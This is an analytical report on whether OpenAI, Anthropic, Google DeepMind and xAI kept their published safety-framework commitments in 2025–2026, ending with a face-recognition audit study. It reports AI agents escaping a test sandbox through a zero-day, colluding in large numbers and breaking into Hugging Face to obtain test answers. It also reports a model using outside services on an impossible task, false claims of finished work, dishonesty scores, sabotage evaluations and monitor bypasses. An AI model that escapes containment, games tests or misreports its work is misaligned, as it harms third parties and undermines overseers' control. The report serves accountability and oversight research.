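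OpenAI has the clearest arrangement for reversing a decision. A board committee can demand reports and review the company leaders' decisions, and the board can order a different course. Google DeepMind used to name three councils responsible for safety decisions but no longer does.

At Anthropic, the power to reverse a decision depends partly on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders can dissolve the Trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to "neutralize" the trustees during a dispute over whether to delay a model. They have not done so. The company sold shares to the public in November 2026, and legal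 experts told NPR that worries about the share price may cloud such decisions.

### Softer wording in 2025

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, so the researchers could compare the old and new versions.

In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI committed to letting outside red teams test its safeguards. In the final version in August, it dropped this commitment and said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases to "may notify", and dropped specific capability thresholds. In July, between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose performance on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds.

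That order of events looks bad for xAI, though a draft is less binding than a final policy. The company also did not drop numbers entirely, since in December METR still described xAI's framework as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

Google DeepMind's revision was more mixed. Version 3.0 covers the risks of manipulation and of models pursuing unintended goals, but it defines some thresholds less precisely. For AI that substantially accelerates AI research, version 2.0 gave the example of doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024, whereas version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also changed its promise that safety cases "will be updated" to "may be updated". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, and without one, outsiders can't tell whether Google DeepMind had found the old wording unworkable.

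The current version of OpenAI's framework also drops a commitment to look for new kinds of risk. An early version described a dedicated team effort to do this, because the company's list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

### When a rival releases a risky model

The clause in OpenAI's April 2025 revision that attracted the most attention concerns competitors. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that the company may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for doing so. The company would first confirm that the risk had really changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its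 safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

A sensible argument for such a clause is that OpenAI prevents less harm by withholding its own model if anyone can already get dangerous help from another company's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. OpenAI has also promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders would at least know that it had made one.

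Two dangerous models can do more harm than one, for instance if the second is easier to use. Rules that depend on rivals can also lower standards across the industry. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework allows it to consider how much risk its model would add compared with competitors' models. If every developer could release a model 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available, the riskiest model would be about 2.6 times as risky after ten such releases. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival would prevent this, provided OpenAI judged the rival's safeguards correctly.

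OpenAI's revision drew criticism for more than the clause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, welcomed the framework's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the commentator thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally didn't say how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

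Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Its central commitment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, was to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

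Anthropic's commitment was never quite as firm as that sounds, because the company could amend the policy with its board's approval. Version 2.2 also had a clause, much like OpenAI's, under which the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards and Anthropic's model would therefore add little risk.

The policy changed fundamentally on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. Anthropic now separates its recommendations for the whole industry from what it will do alone. For its own part, it promised regular Risk Reports, some with outside review, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

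In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to what it had learned in more than two years of using the policy. It had found capability thresholds much harder to judge than it expected, because tests could show that a model was near a threshold but not whether it had crossed it. It also said that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet some of the requirements for more dangerous models on its own, such as security strong enough to keep out the most capable states.

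Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping model training at Anthropic would not help anyone, and that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in his own published account that he had been pushing for the change for about a year and that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. He accepted that many people had understood the policy as an irrevocable promise, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

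His worry about distortion is a serious one. If a company must stop when a model crosses a threshold, and no available safeguard would let it continue, its staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. The commitment to stop could therefore make the tests less reliable. A company that hasn't made this commitment can more easily admit that a model is dangerous, but the admission is less useful if the company doesn't have to act on it.

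Critics concentrated on that loss. One of the Future of Life Institute's experts judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included it in a list of Anthropic's decisions that he thought conflicted with its image as a safety company. He added that Anthropic had been the first to publish a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. (OpenAI published a similar document in May 2026.)

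*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts Dario Amodei's reply to Calvin, which listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying Mythos, filtering biological content aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agreed that these costs were substantial, though he thought other considerations had forced several of the decisions. The list is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders sometimes put safety ahead of revenue. But it doesn't replace the promise, which told outsiders in advance when the company would do so.

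Anthropic has kept revising the policy, reaching version 3.4 by 8 July. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes updates since the previous report to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and to the rules on redaction and review. Readers can at least see that these thresholds changed, which they can't do with the thresholds OpenAI keeps private.

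Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* similarly preserves the original text of each goal that the company has completed or meaningfully altered. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of becoming, by 1 January 2027, at least as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards as all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined. It expressed only moderate confidence that it would succeed. In October, it reported that an automated system had met the goal. This is a real achievement if the comparison was fair, but Anthropic made the comparison itself. The goal also committed Anthropic to building something useful, which requires much less sacrifice than giving up a model.

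### Learning from experience or escaping a cost

A company should be able to correct a bad policy. Nobody had written a safety framework before 2023, and a company that never revised its first one would be ignoring what it had learned. But the earlier worked example suggests that a developer might also revise its framework because a test has flagged its model and its promise has become much more burdensome to keep.

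The developer can act before a flag, because it can see one becoming more likely as its models become more dangerous. In the example, the promise earned the developer 10 units of goodwill, and keeping it would lose the developer 30 units after each flag. The average loss is therefore larger than the gain once the chance of a flag exceeds one in three. A developer that cares only about this balance would then withdraw the promise before it fell due, and nobody could accuse it of breaking its word.

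The timing of Anthropic's change fits that account. In February 2026, the company's case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research rested mainly on the staff survey that METR later criticised, so the old promise may have been close to taking effect. But the timing also fits the more generous account, since a company discovers that a threshold is hard to judge only when its models come near it.

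The lessons companies say they learned justify different changes to their frameworks. The finding that tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold would justify a change even if Anthropic had no competitors. The finding that competitors will not stop concerns what a company gives up by pausing. It was also foreseeable, since a promise to pause alone matters mainly when other companies carry on. Anthropic's difficulty with thresholds is therefore a good reason to rewrite them, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause. Its difficulty with security lies in between, because a requirement that no company can meet would amount to a permanent ban unless governments helped.

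Kaplan could still be right that the world may be no safer if a careful company stops and less careful ones take its place. In that case, Anthropic's 2023 promise was a mistake, and the company was right to correct it. But people gave Anthropic credit for a promise that no longer applies, and some may have chosen to work there because of it.

Anthropic's conduct since February counts somewhat in its favour. No promise required the delay in pretraining that Amodei described on 30 November. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. A company that had dropped its promise only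 to avoid delays would be unlikely to volunteer for one. However, Anthropic chose the length of this delay and could end it at any time, whereas the old promise would have lasted until the safeguards were ready.

The new policy may also become stricter. Anthropic's prospectus discusses possible changes "to keep humans in control of frontier model development", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Techkoll's Swedish summary of a Financial Times report says the company activated part of its existing policy shortly before the share sale.

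xAI and Google DeepMind did not clearly explain why they softened their wording, so it is harder to defend the changes as the result of learning. Stelling and colleagues contrast them with Anthropic, which published extensive reasons for its changes. Outsiders can check published reasons, even when those reasons are self-serving.

Internal records would be better evidence. If Karnofsky already criticised the thresholds in his proposals from early 2025, before any model came close to the harder ones, that would suggest Anthropic was learning. If the proposals gained support only after staff predicted that the next model would trigger a pause, it would be more likely that Anthropic was trying to escape its promise. Board papers could also show whether anyone considered keeping the promise and repairing the thresholds. An outside reviewer could read these records and report the order of events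 without publishing the records themselves.

Companies could make future revisions easier to judge by waiting to weaken a policy until they had assessed their next major model under the old one. A company would then gain little by revising its policy to escape a commitment, because the commitment would still apply when it fell due. If the company was instead revising the policy because of something it had learned, the delay would usually set it back only a few months. There would need to be an exception for rules that were themselves dangerous, and an outside body could decide which cases qualified.

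## Whether promised reviews and safeguards followed when conditions changed

If a developer leaves a promise in place, and the promise, its trigger and the developer's response are all public, outsiders can say whether the developer kept the promise, kept it late or broke it. Often, though, the developer and outsiders disagree about the trigger, which leaves the promise disputed, or only the developer knows a crucial fact, so outsiders can't know whether the promise was kept.

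Several of the allegations about broken promises come from the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies and tracks changes to their safety policies. It has a reason to look for violations, so its claims need checking against what the companies published. OpenAI's system cards are detailed enough to check them against, but the evidence about Google and xAI depends more on the Midas Project's own reporting.

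### A safeguard that depended on autonomy

OpenAI's framework requires several safeguards for models rated "High" in cybersecurity. Some protect against customers who misuse the model. Others protect against the model when OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale, because a model that is good at hacking might copy its own files out of the company or sabotage research. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, so it was the first test of whether OpenAI would apply these safeguards as promised.

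When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, it had protections against misuse but did not claim to have adequate protections for internal use. In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the internal safeguards only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without help, and that it had no evidence the model was autonomous enough to meet that condition.

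OpenAI also had no robust test for long-range autonomy and no threshold for it. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. So by OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depended on a condition that the company could not measure properly.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. OpenAI replied that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model lacked long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the framework's wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

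A commentary from April 2025, before any model was affected, gives some support to both sides. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment, among the consequences of a High cyber rating, but qualifies this with "probably". The critics' reading was therefore the natural one, though there was already some doubt about it before February, when the promise first mattered and OpenAI resolved the ambiguity in its own favour.

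The autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex is harder to judge. In the same card, OpenAI reported that CAISI, the US government's testing body, saw the model make meaningful progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. It also wrote that the model's results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and used those results to justify the High rating. These findings were a reason to doubt that a few substitute tests could rule out the model's ability to carry out a long plan against its developer's wishes, though they don't prove that it had that ability.

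OpenAI applied a different standard of proof to each half of the condition. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it required positive evidence of autonomy before acting. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy, the safeguards would have been due in February, even under its own reading of the condition.

Apollo Research told GPT-5.3-Codex to sabotage another model in a series of short exercises, for example by inserting a hidden flaw. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and did better than human experts. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to cause harm. OpenAI's argument about autonomy rested mainly on this inability. However, these exercises did not test whether the model would attempt sabotage without being told to, or whether it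 could hide sabotage from a realistic monitor.

OpenAI had some internal protection. For five months it had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, and the results suggested that the model had little tendency to misbehave. But the monitor checked activity only afterwards, so it could not prevent harm. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which it argues that its protections are sufficient. The Midas Project was therefore right in its central factual claim that OpenAI lacked the protections the critics thought the framework required, but whether the framework required them remains disputed.

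### What OpenAI reported as its models improved

A safeguard that waits for a condition is useful only if somebody keeps checking for the condition. OpenAI said in February that it was working on better tests of long-range autonomy. Its next three system cards for major models show how its account developed:

| System card | What OpenAI wrote about long-range autonomy | Other evidence in the same card |
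|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March | No evidence of it | Better planning and tracking in long cyber scenarios |
| GPT-5.5, April | No evidence of it | Slightly more misaligned behaviour in most categories, none of high severity |
| GPT-5.6, July | No statement | Research into software flaws lasting several days |

In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card, OpenAI based its conclusion about the model's autonomy partly on its staff's experience with similar models, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, which had often lost track of their goals. This was weak evidence, because GPT-5.4 had just surpassed GPT-5.3-Codex on a related test. It had solved five of the long scenarios set by Irregular, the outside security company, while GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none.

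For GPT-5.5, OpenAI again relied on TerminalBench and on limits it had observed in internal use. By July, such limits were becoming harder to find. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had sustained investigations of widely used software for several days, although within campaigns that were supervised and redirected. The model's card has no section on the risks of internal deployment, as earlier cards did, so it does not state whether the February condition had been met by then.

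By then OpenAI also had the internal model that disproved the Erdős conjecture. It had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods, so the model very likely had long-range autonomy. OpenAI did not publish the model's cyber rating, but it had treated its main releases since February as High. If this model was High too, then under OpenAI's own reading it needed safeguards before staff used it widely. OpenAI limited the number of staff with access from the start, but it added a monitor that follows whole sessions only after the model had escaped its sandbox.

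The GPT-5.6 evaluations also included a warning. UK AISI gave Sol a cyber task that was impossible to complete. Sol used non-sensitive login details to run code on an outside service, which set off a security alert at UK AISI. OpenAI reported this in the system card, in a paragraph on attempted cheating. Two days after the card was published, OpenAI's own agents left a cyber test and attacked another company.

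### The breach of Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that OpenAI initially disclosed that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of a closed test environment. The agents exploited a zero-day, a previously unknown software flaw, to reach the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

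In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Either way, they pursued the task for days by means nobody had approved.

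This largely removes OpenAI's February defence for later models. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the model that attacked Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI could answer that the breach happened during a test, whereas the promise concerned large-scale internal use, but its staff had also been using Sol for their own work before the release. Sol was High in cybersecurity and had taken part in an attack that lasted for days, so on OpenAI's reading the internal safeguards were due by July at the latest. Some doubt remains because the unreleased model may have done most of the difficult work.

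The existing protections did not stop the attack, and OpenAI did not identify its own agents until a week after it ended. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company then tightened sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, a substantial amount for a company that competes on it.

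By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. It had also cut its training systems off from the internet and was having teams of its strongest models try to escape. These measures are much closer to what the critics had wanted in February. They came late by OpenAI's own reading of its promise, because the condition had occurred before the company strengthened its protections.

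### Whether the models had reached "Critical"

The breach also raised the question of whether OpenAI's stronger promise for "Critical" models applied. Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's framework. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target, "given only a high level desired goal".

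Nolan quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of such a model until the company has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this only requires OpenAI to specify the standards before it continues, which it could do by writing a document. Calvin took the framework to mean that OpenAI must put the safeguards in place first. That would protect much better, and it fits the summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, which says Critical systems need safeguards during development.

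Calvin thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if it was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Johnston thought the models were Critical on a plain reading, but he acknowledged that the first definition requires exploits of every severity and that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had managed the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

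Another reason the first definition fits poorly is that breaking into one company does not show that a model can break into many critical systems. Two days before the attack, OpenAI had published tests in which Sol failed to produce a working exploit of critical severity in any of the hardened software it examined. The second definition fits better because the agents had a test to complete and chose the target and the method themselves. Even so, it is debatable whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the strategy was new.

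OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, that its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review, and that it would publish a technical report. OpenAI could reasonably want the facts before assigning a rating, but in February, when it could not rule out High, it had treated the model as High while it looked for better evidence. Doing the same in July would have meant treating the unreleased model as Critical and halting its development during the review.

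In March of that year, OpenAI publicly reassessed another rating and concluded that GPT-5 had not been High in biology after all. The Decoder notes that the framework allows OpenAI to reopen a safety assessment when new data appear. OpenAI based its conclusion on the trial of novices doing virology work, which left considerable uncertainty. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI models made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. OpenAI had a published trial to work from in March, whereas in July it was still investigating. Even so, it gave outsiders a detailed argument for lowering one rating but did not tell them whether the other should be raised.

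### The August pauses and the September rating

OpenAI moved quickly when the question came up again with a different model. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Reuters reported that OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls.

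Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Astra was not the unreleased model that had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) likewise treats the breach and the evidence about Astra as separate developments that both made stronger monitoring and containment more urgent. OpenAI's answer about Astra therefore did not settle the rating of the model that attacked Hugging Face.

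On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run of this kind, which it started on 28 August. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, limiting its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced requests for hacking help.

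OpenAI's pauses were costly and public, but they did not halt all development. The company stopped certain kinds of training and Astra work that did not meet its new controls, which suggests that other work on Astra continued. OpenAI can reasonably argue that its promise allowed this, because the promise lasts only until the company has specified adequate standards, and the new controls may have been those standards.

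To check that argument, outsiders would need to know when OpenAI wrote the standards and which work continued before then. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that it covers how the company will "show externally that the safeguards are sufficient", but dated standards do not appear to be public. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI offered early guidelines for such documents and was still working on a framework to codify them. This makes it harder to believe that OpenAI had finished the work the promise called for, though it may still have had standards for Astra in August, since a company can protect a model before it has settled how to document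 the protection.

Whether the promise caused the pauses is just as uncertain. OpenAI might have paused because of the breach alone. The framework probably had some influence, because it gave staff and critics a term for the level of danger and a stated consequence they could ask about.

### The framework that OpenAI has not yet rewritten

In February, OpenAI promised that future versions of its Preparedness Framework would state more explicitly what it meant about internal safeguards, and called this a core focus of its updates. In May, it published a separate document about its legal duties, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. By August, Axios was reporting that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

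No new version appears to have come out by the end of November. OpenAI had set no deadline, but it released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under wording that it had itself called ambiguous. Even a one-paragraph amendment in February would have settled what the company meant and made the disagreement about autonomy easier to resolve after July.

OpenAI's practice has improved faster than its framework. That is better than the reverse, but outsiders cannot tell which of the new measures OpenAI has committed to keeping.

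### Google's rule on retesting

Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the Midas Project's account of what followed.

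The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, the spokesperson added that Google had run more safety tests and that these supported the launch. One week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

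The comparison of scores exaggerates the update's effect, because Deep Think uses more computing power per question than the ordinary model. The previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline. Puzzle scores are also weak evidence of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Still, a gain this large on a reasoning test is a good reason to test the model again for dangerous abilities, which is all that Google's rule requires.

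Google may have retested the updated model for severe risks before the launch. Its framework commits it to run evaluations but not to publish the results, and the spokesperson said that it had run more tests. Google's other answer, that its existing evaluations applied, seems to make new ones unnecessary, but a company can think its old tests sufficient and run others as a precaution. Without dates or results, nobody outside Google can tell whether it retested the model for these risks in time.

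### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI set a number. Its August 2025 framework included a limit based on MASK, a test of whether a model will state things that contradict what it appears to believe. According to Gallagher, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time. A week later, it released a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

xAI explained that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. There is something to this, because a test built around questions and answers may say little about how a model writes software. Gallagher argues that dishonesty is more dangerous in a coding agent, which can act on a computer while its user is not watching. Sol's false claims about finished work show why she might be right.

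Unless the framework exempted coding models, xAI did not keep its promise. If the company thought the test was unsuitable for those models, it could have exempted them when it published the limit a week earlier. When an exemption appears only after a model has failed, it is hard to tell whether the exemption is justified or just an excuse.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but her comparison with the limit makes sense only if it is the rate of dishonesty. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could move such a score by about three percentage points either way, so a model at 49% may be no more honest than one at 51%. xAI kept to its limit, but the result was too close to show that the model was really below it.

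xAI had also been late with the framework itself. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised world leaders that they would publish and follow such policies. In February 2025, xAI produced a draft that Gallagher describes as mostly placeholders. It published a fuller version six months after the deadline.

### Deep research and the persuasion question

OpenAI's case comes closest to a conditional commitment to reassess. Deep research is a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. In its *Deep research System Card* (2025), OpenAI originally wrote that it would offer the model only in ChatGPT, and not yet through its API, while it reconsidered its approach to persuasion. The API lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. It also makes it easier to produce text in bulk, which matters if the concern is large-scale manipulation.

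Two months later, OpenAI published the revised framework. The commentary from that April lists its three main categories as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion, which the old framework had tracked, was no longer among them; OpenAI handled it through other policies. In June 2025, OpenAI released deep research models through the API.

OpenAI may well have done what it said, since reconsidering persuasion could lead it to decide that the rules for ordinary misuse should cover it. There are good arguments for that decision, because it is difficult to connect a persuasive model to a specific catastrophe. But moving persuasion to another category does not show how persuasive this model was or what safeguards its release through the API required. If OpenAI tested this before June, it does not appear to have published the results. The rules changed before the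 release, but outsiders do not know whether the review informed the release.

### Publishing results with each release

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* promises that the company will keep publishing its findings on severe risks "with each frontier model release". In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro alongside GPT-5.4 Thinking but published a system card only for Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a forum post from the time, reports finding no public safety evaluations of Pro.

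They thought it likely, though they were guessing, that OpenAI had tested Pro less thoroughly than Thinking. They also thought it very unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk. But the promise covers publication, so private tests would not have fulfilled it. OpenAI's best defence would be that Pro is a version of the same model and the Thinking card covers both. If Pro counts as a separate frontier model, OpenAI did not keep this promise.

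### Promises that developers kept

Developers have also kept burdensome promises. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, a rating that required safeguards against misuse before release under the company's framework. OpenAI wasn't certain the model deserved the rating, but it launched the model with several safeguards, as required. These included the monitor that red teamers bypassed, so it is debatable whether the safeguards were good enough.

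In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 precautions, which included stronger security around the model's files and filters against help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these precautions, but could no longer rule it out. Shortly before the release, it had narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. This made the promised safeguards easier to deliver, though the rest of them still took substantial work.

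OpenAI also kept its July promise to publish a technical report on the Hugging Face breach. The report came out on 26 August, the same day as reviews by METR and Redwood Research. Publishing a report is a much smaller commitment than halting development, but it was still useful because outsiders could compare OpenAI's account with two others.

Anthropic itself reported the clearest example of a late evaluation. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after the deadline in its policy. It said it had used the time to improve the tests and that the risk was minimal. The delay probably made no difference to anyone's safety. Outsiders know about it only because Anthropic had set a deadline and reported missing it.

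### The verdicts, and why they are not a compliance rate

| Promise | Did the trigger occur? | What the developer did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: misuse safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity | Yes, February 2026 | Launched GPT-5.3-Codex with them | Kept |
| OpenAI: internal safeguards for such a model, as critics read the framework | Yes, if their reading is right | Relied on monitoring after the event | Disputed |
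| OpenAI: the same safeguards, as OpenAI reads the framework | Yes, by July 2026 | Strengthened them after the breach | Late |
| OpenAI: halt development at Critical (unreleased model in the breach) | Disputed | Gave no public answer on the rating | Disputed |
| OpenAI: halt development at Critical (Astra) | Yes, by September 2026 | Paused some work, then released the model with limits | Unknowable |
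| OpenAI: clarify the framework in a future version | No date set | Began a rewrite | Not kept so far |
| OpenAI: report on the Hugging Face breach | Yes | Published in August 2026 | Kept |
| OpenAI: publish findings with each frontier release | Yes, if GPT-5.4 Pro counts | Published a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking only | Not kept, if Pro counts |
| OpenAI: keep deep research out of the API while reconsidering persuasion | Not clear when the review ended | Changed its categories, then released it | Unknowable |
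| Google: retest after a material gain | Probably, February 2026 | Said it ran additional tests | Unknowable |
| xAI: no deployment above 50% dishonesty | Yes, August 2025 | Released Grok Code Fast 1 | Not kept, unless coding models were exempt |
| xAI: publish a framework by February 2025 | Yes | Published a draft, then a fuller version in August | Late |
| Anthropic: finish evaluations by a set date | Yes, 2024 | Finished three days after it | Late |
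| Anthropic: stronger safeguards once it could not rule out the need | Yes, May 2025 | Released Claude Opus 4 with them | Kept |

The percentage of promises kept depends on how the promises in this table are counted. The developers clearly kept three of the 14, or 21%. Including promises kept late raises that to six, or 43%. The table also splits OpenAI's promise about internal safeguards into two rows because it can be read two ways, and its promise to halt into two because it may have applied to two models. Merging each pair would change the figures again, even though the companies' conduct would be the same.

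A percentage would also give a three-day delay the same weight as the release of a model that had failed its developer's own limit. The cases are not a random sample, since most are in the table because a critic complained, an accident drew attention to them or the developer volunteered the information. Promises that companies keep without trouble rarely make news. OpenAI fills nine of the 14 rows, partly because it publishes long system cards that outsiders can check against its framework.

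Promises that are too vague to break distort the comparison most. xAI's 50% limit was crude, but anyone could see that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded it. If xAI had promised only to "consider" a model's honesty, the same release would have broken no promise, and the company would have a better record in this table. Ranking developers by the share of promises they keep would therefore favor those that promise least.

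## Whether publicity, law and outside audit make developers act

Developers often lose little when they break a promise or make one too vague to break. Outsiders have tried to change this by publicising bad results, making companies' own policies legally binding and sending in auditors. Of these, only publicity has been tested in a before-and-after study, which dates from 2018 and concerns a much simpler kind of AI.

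### Companies named in an audit, and companies left out

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (under the name Face++) sold them for use in other firms' products. The photographs showed members of parliaments, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of people with lighter and darker skin. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on the group they recognised best. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the results in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018.

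Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
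| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about six months. Their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates, so the finding probably passes the strict test for those two.

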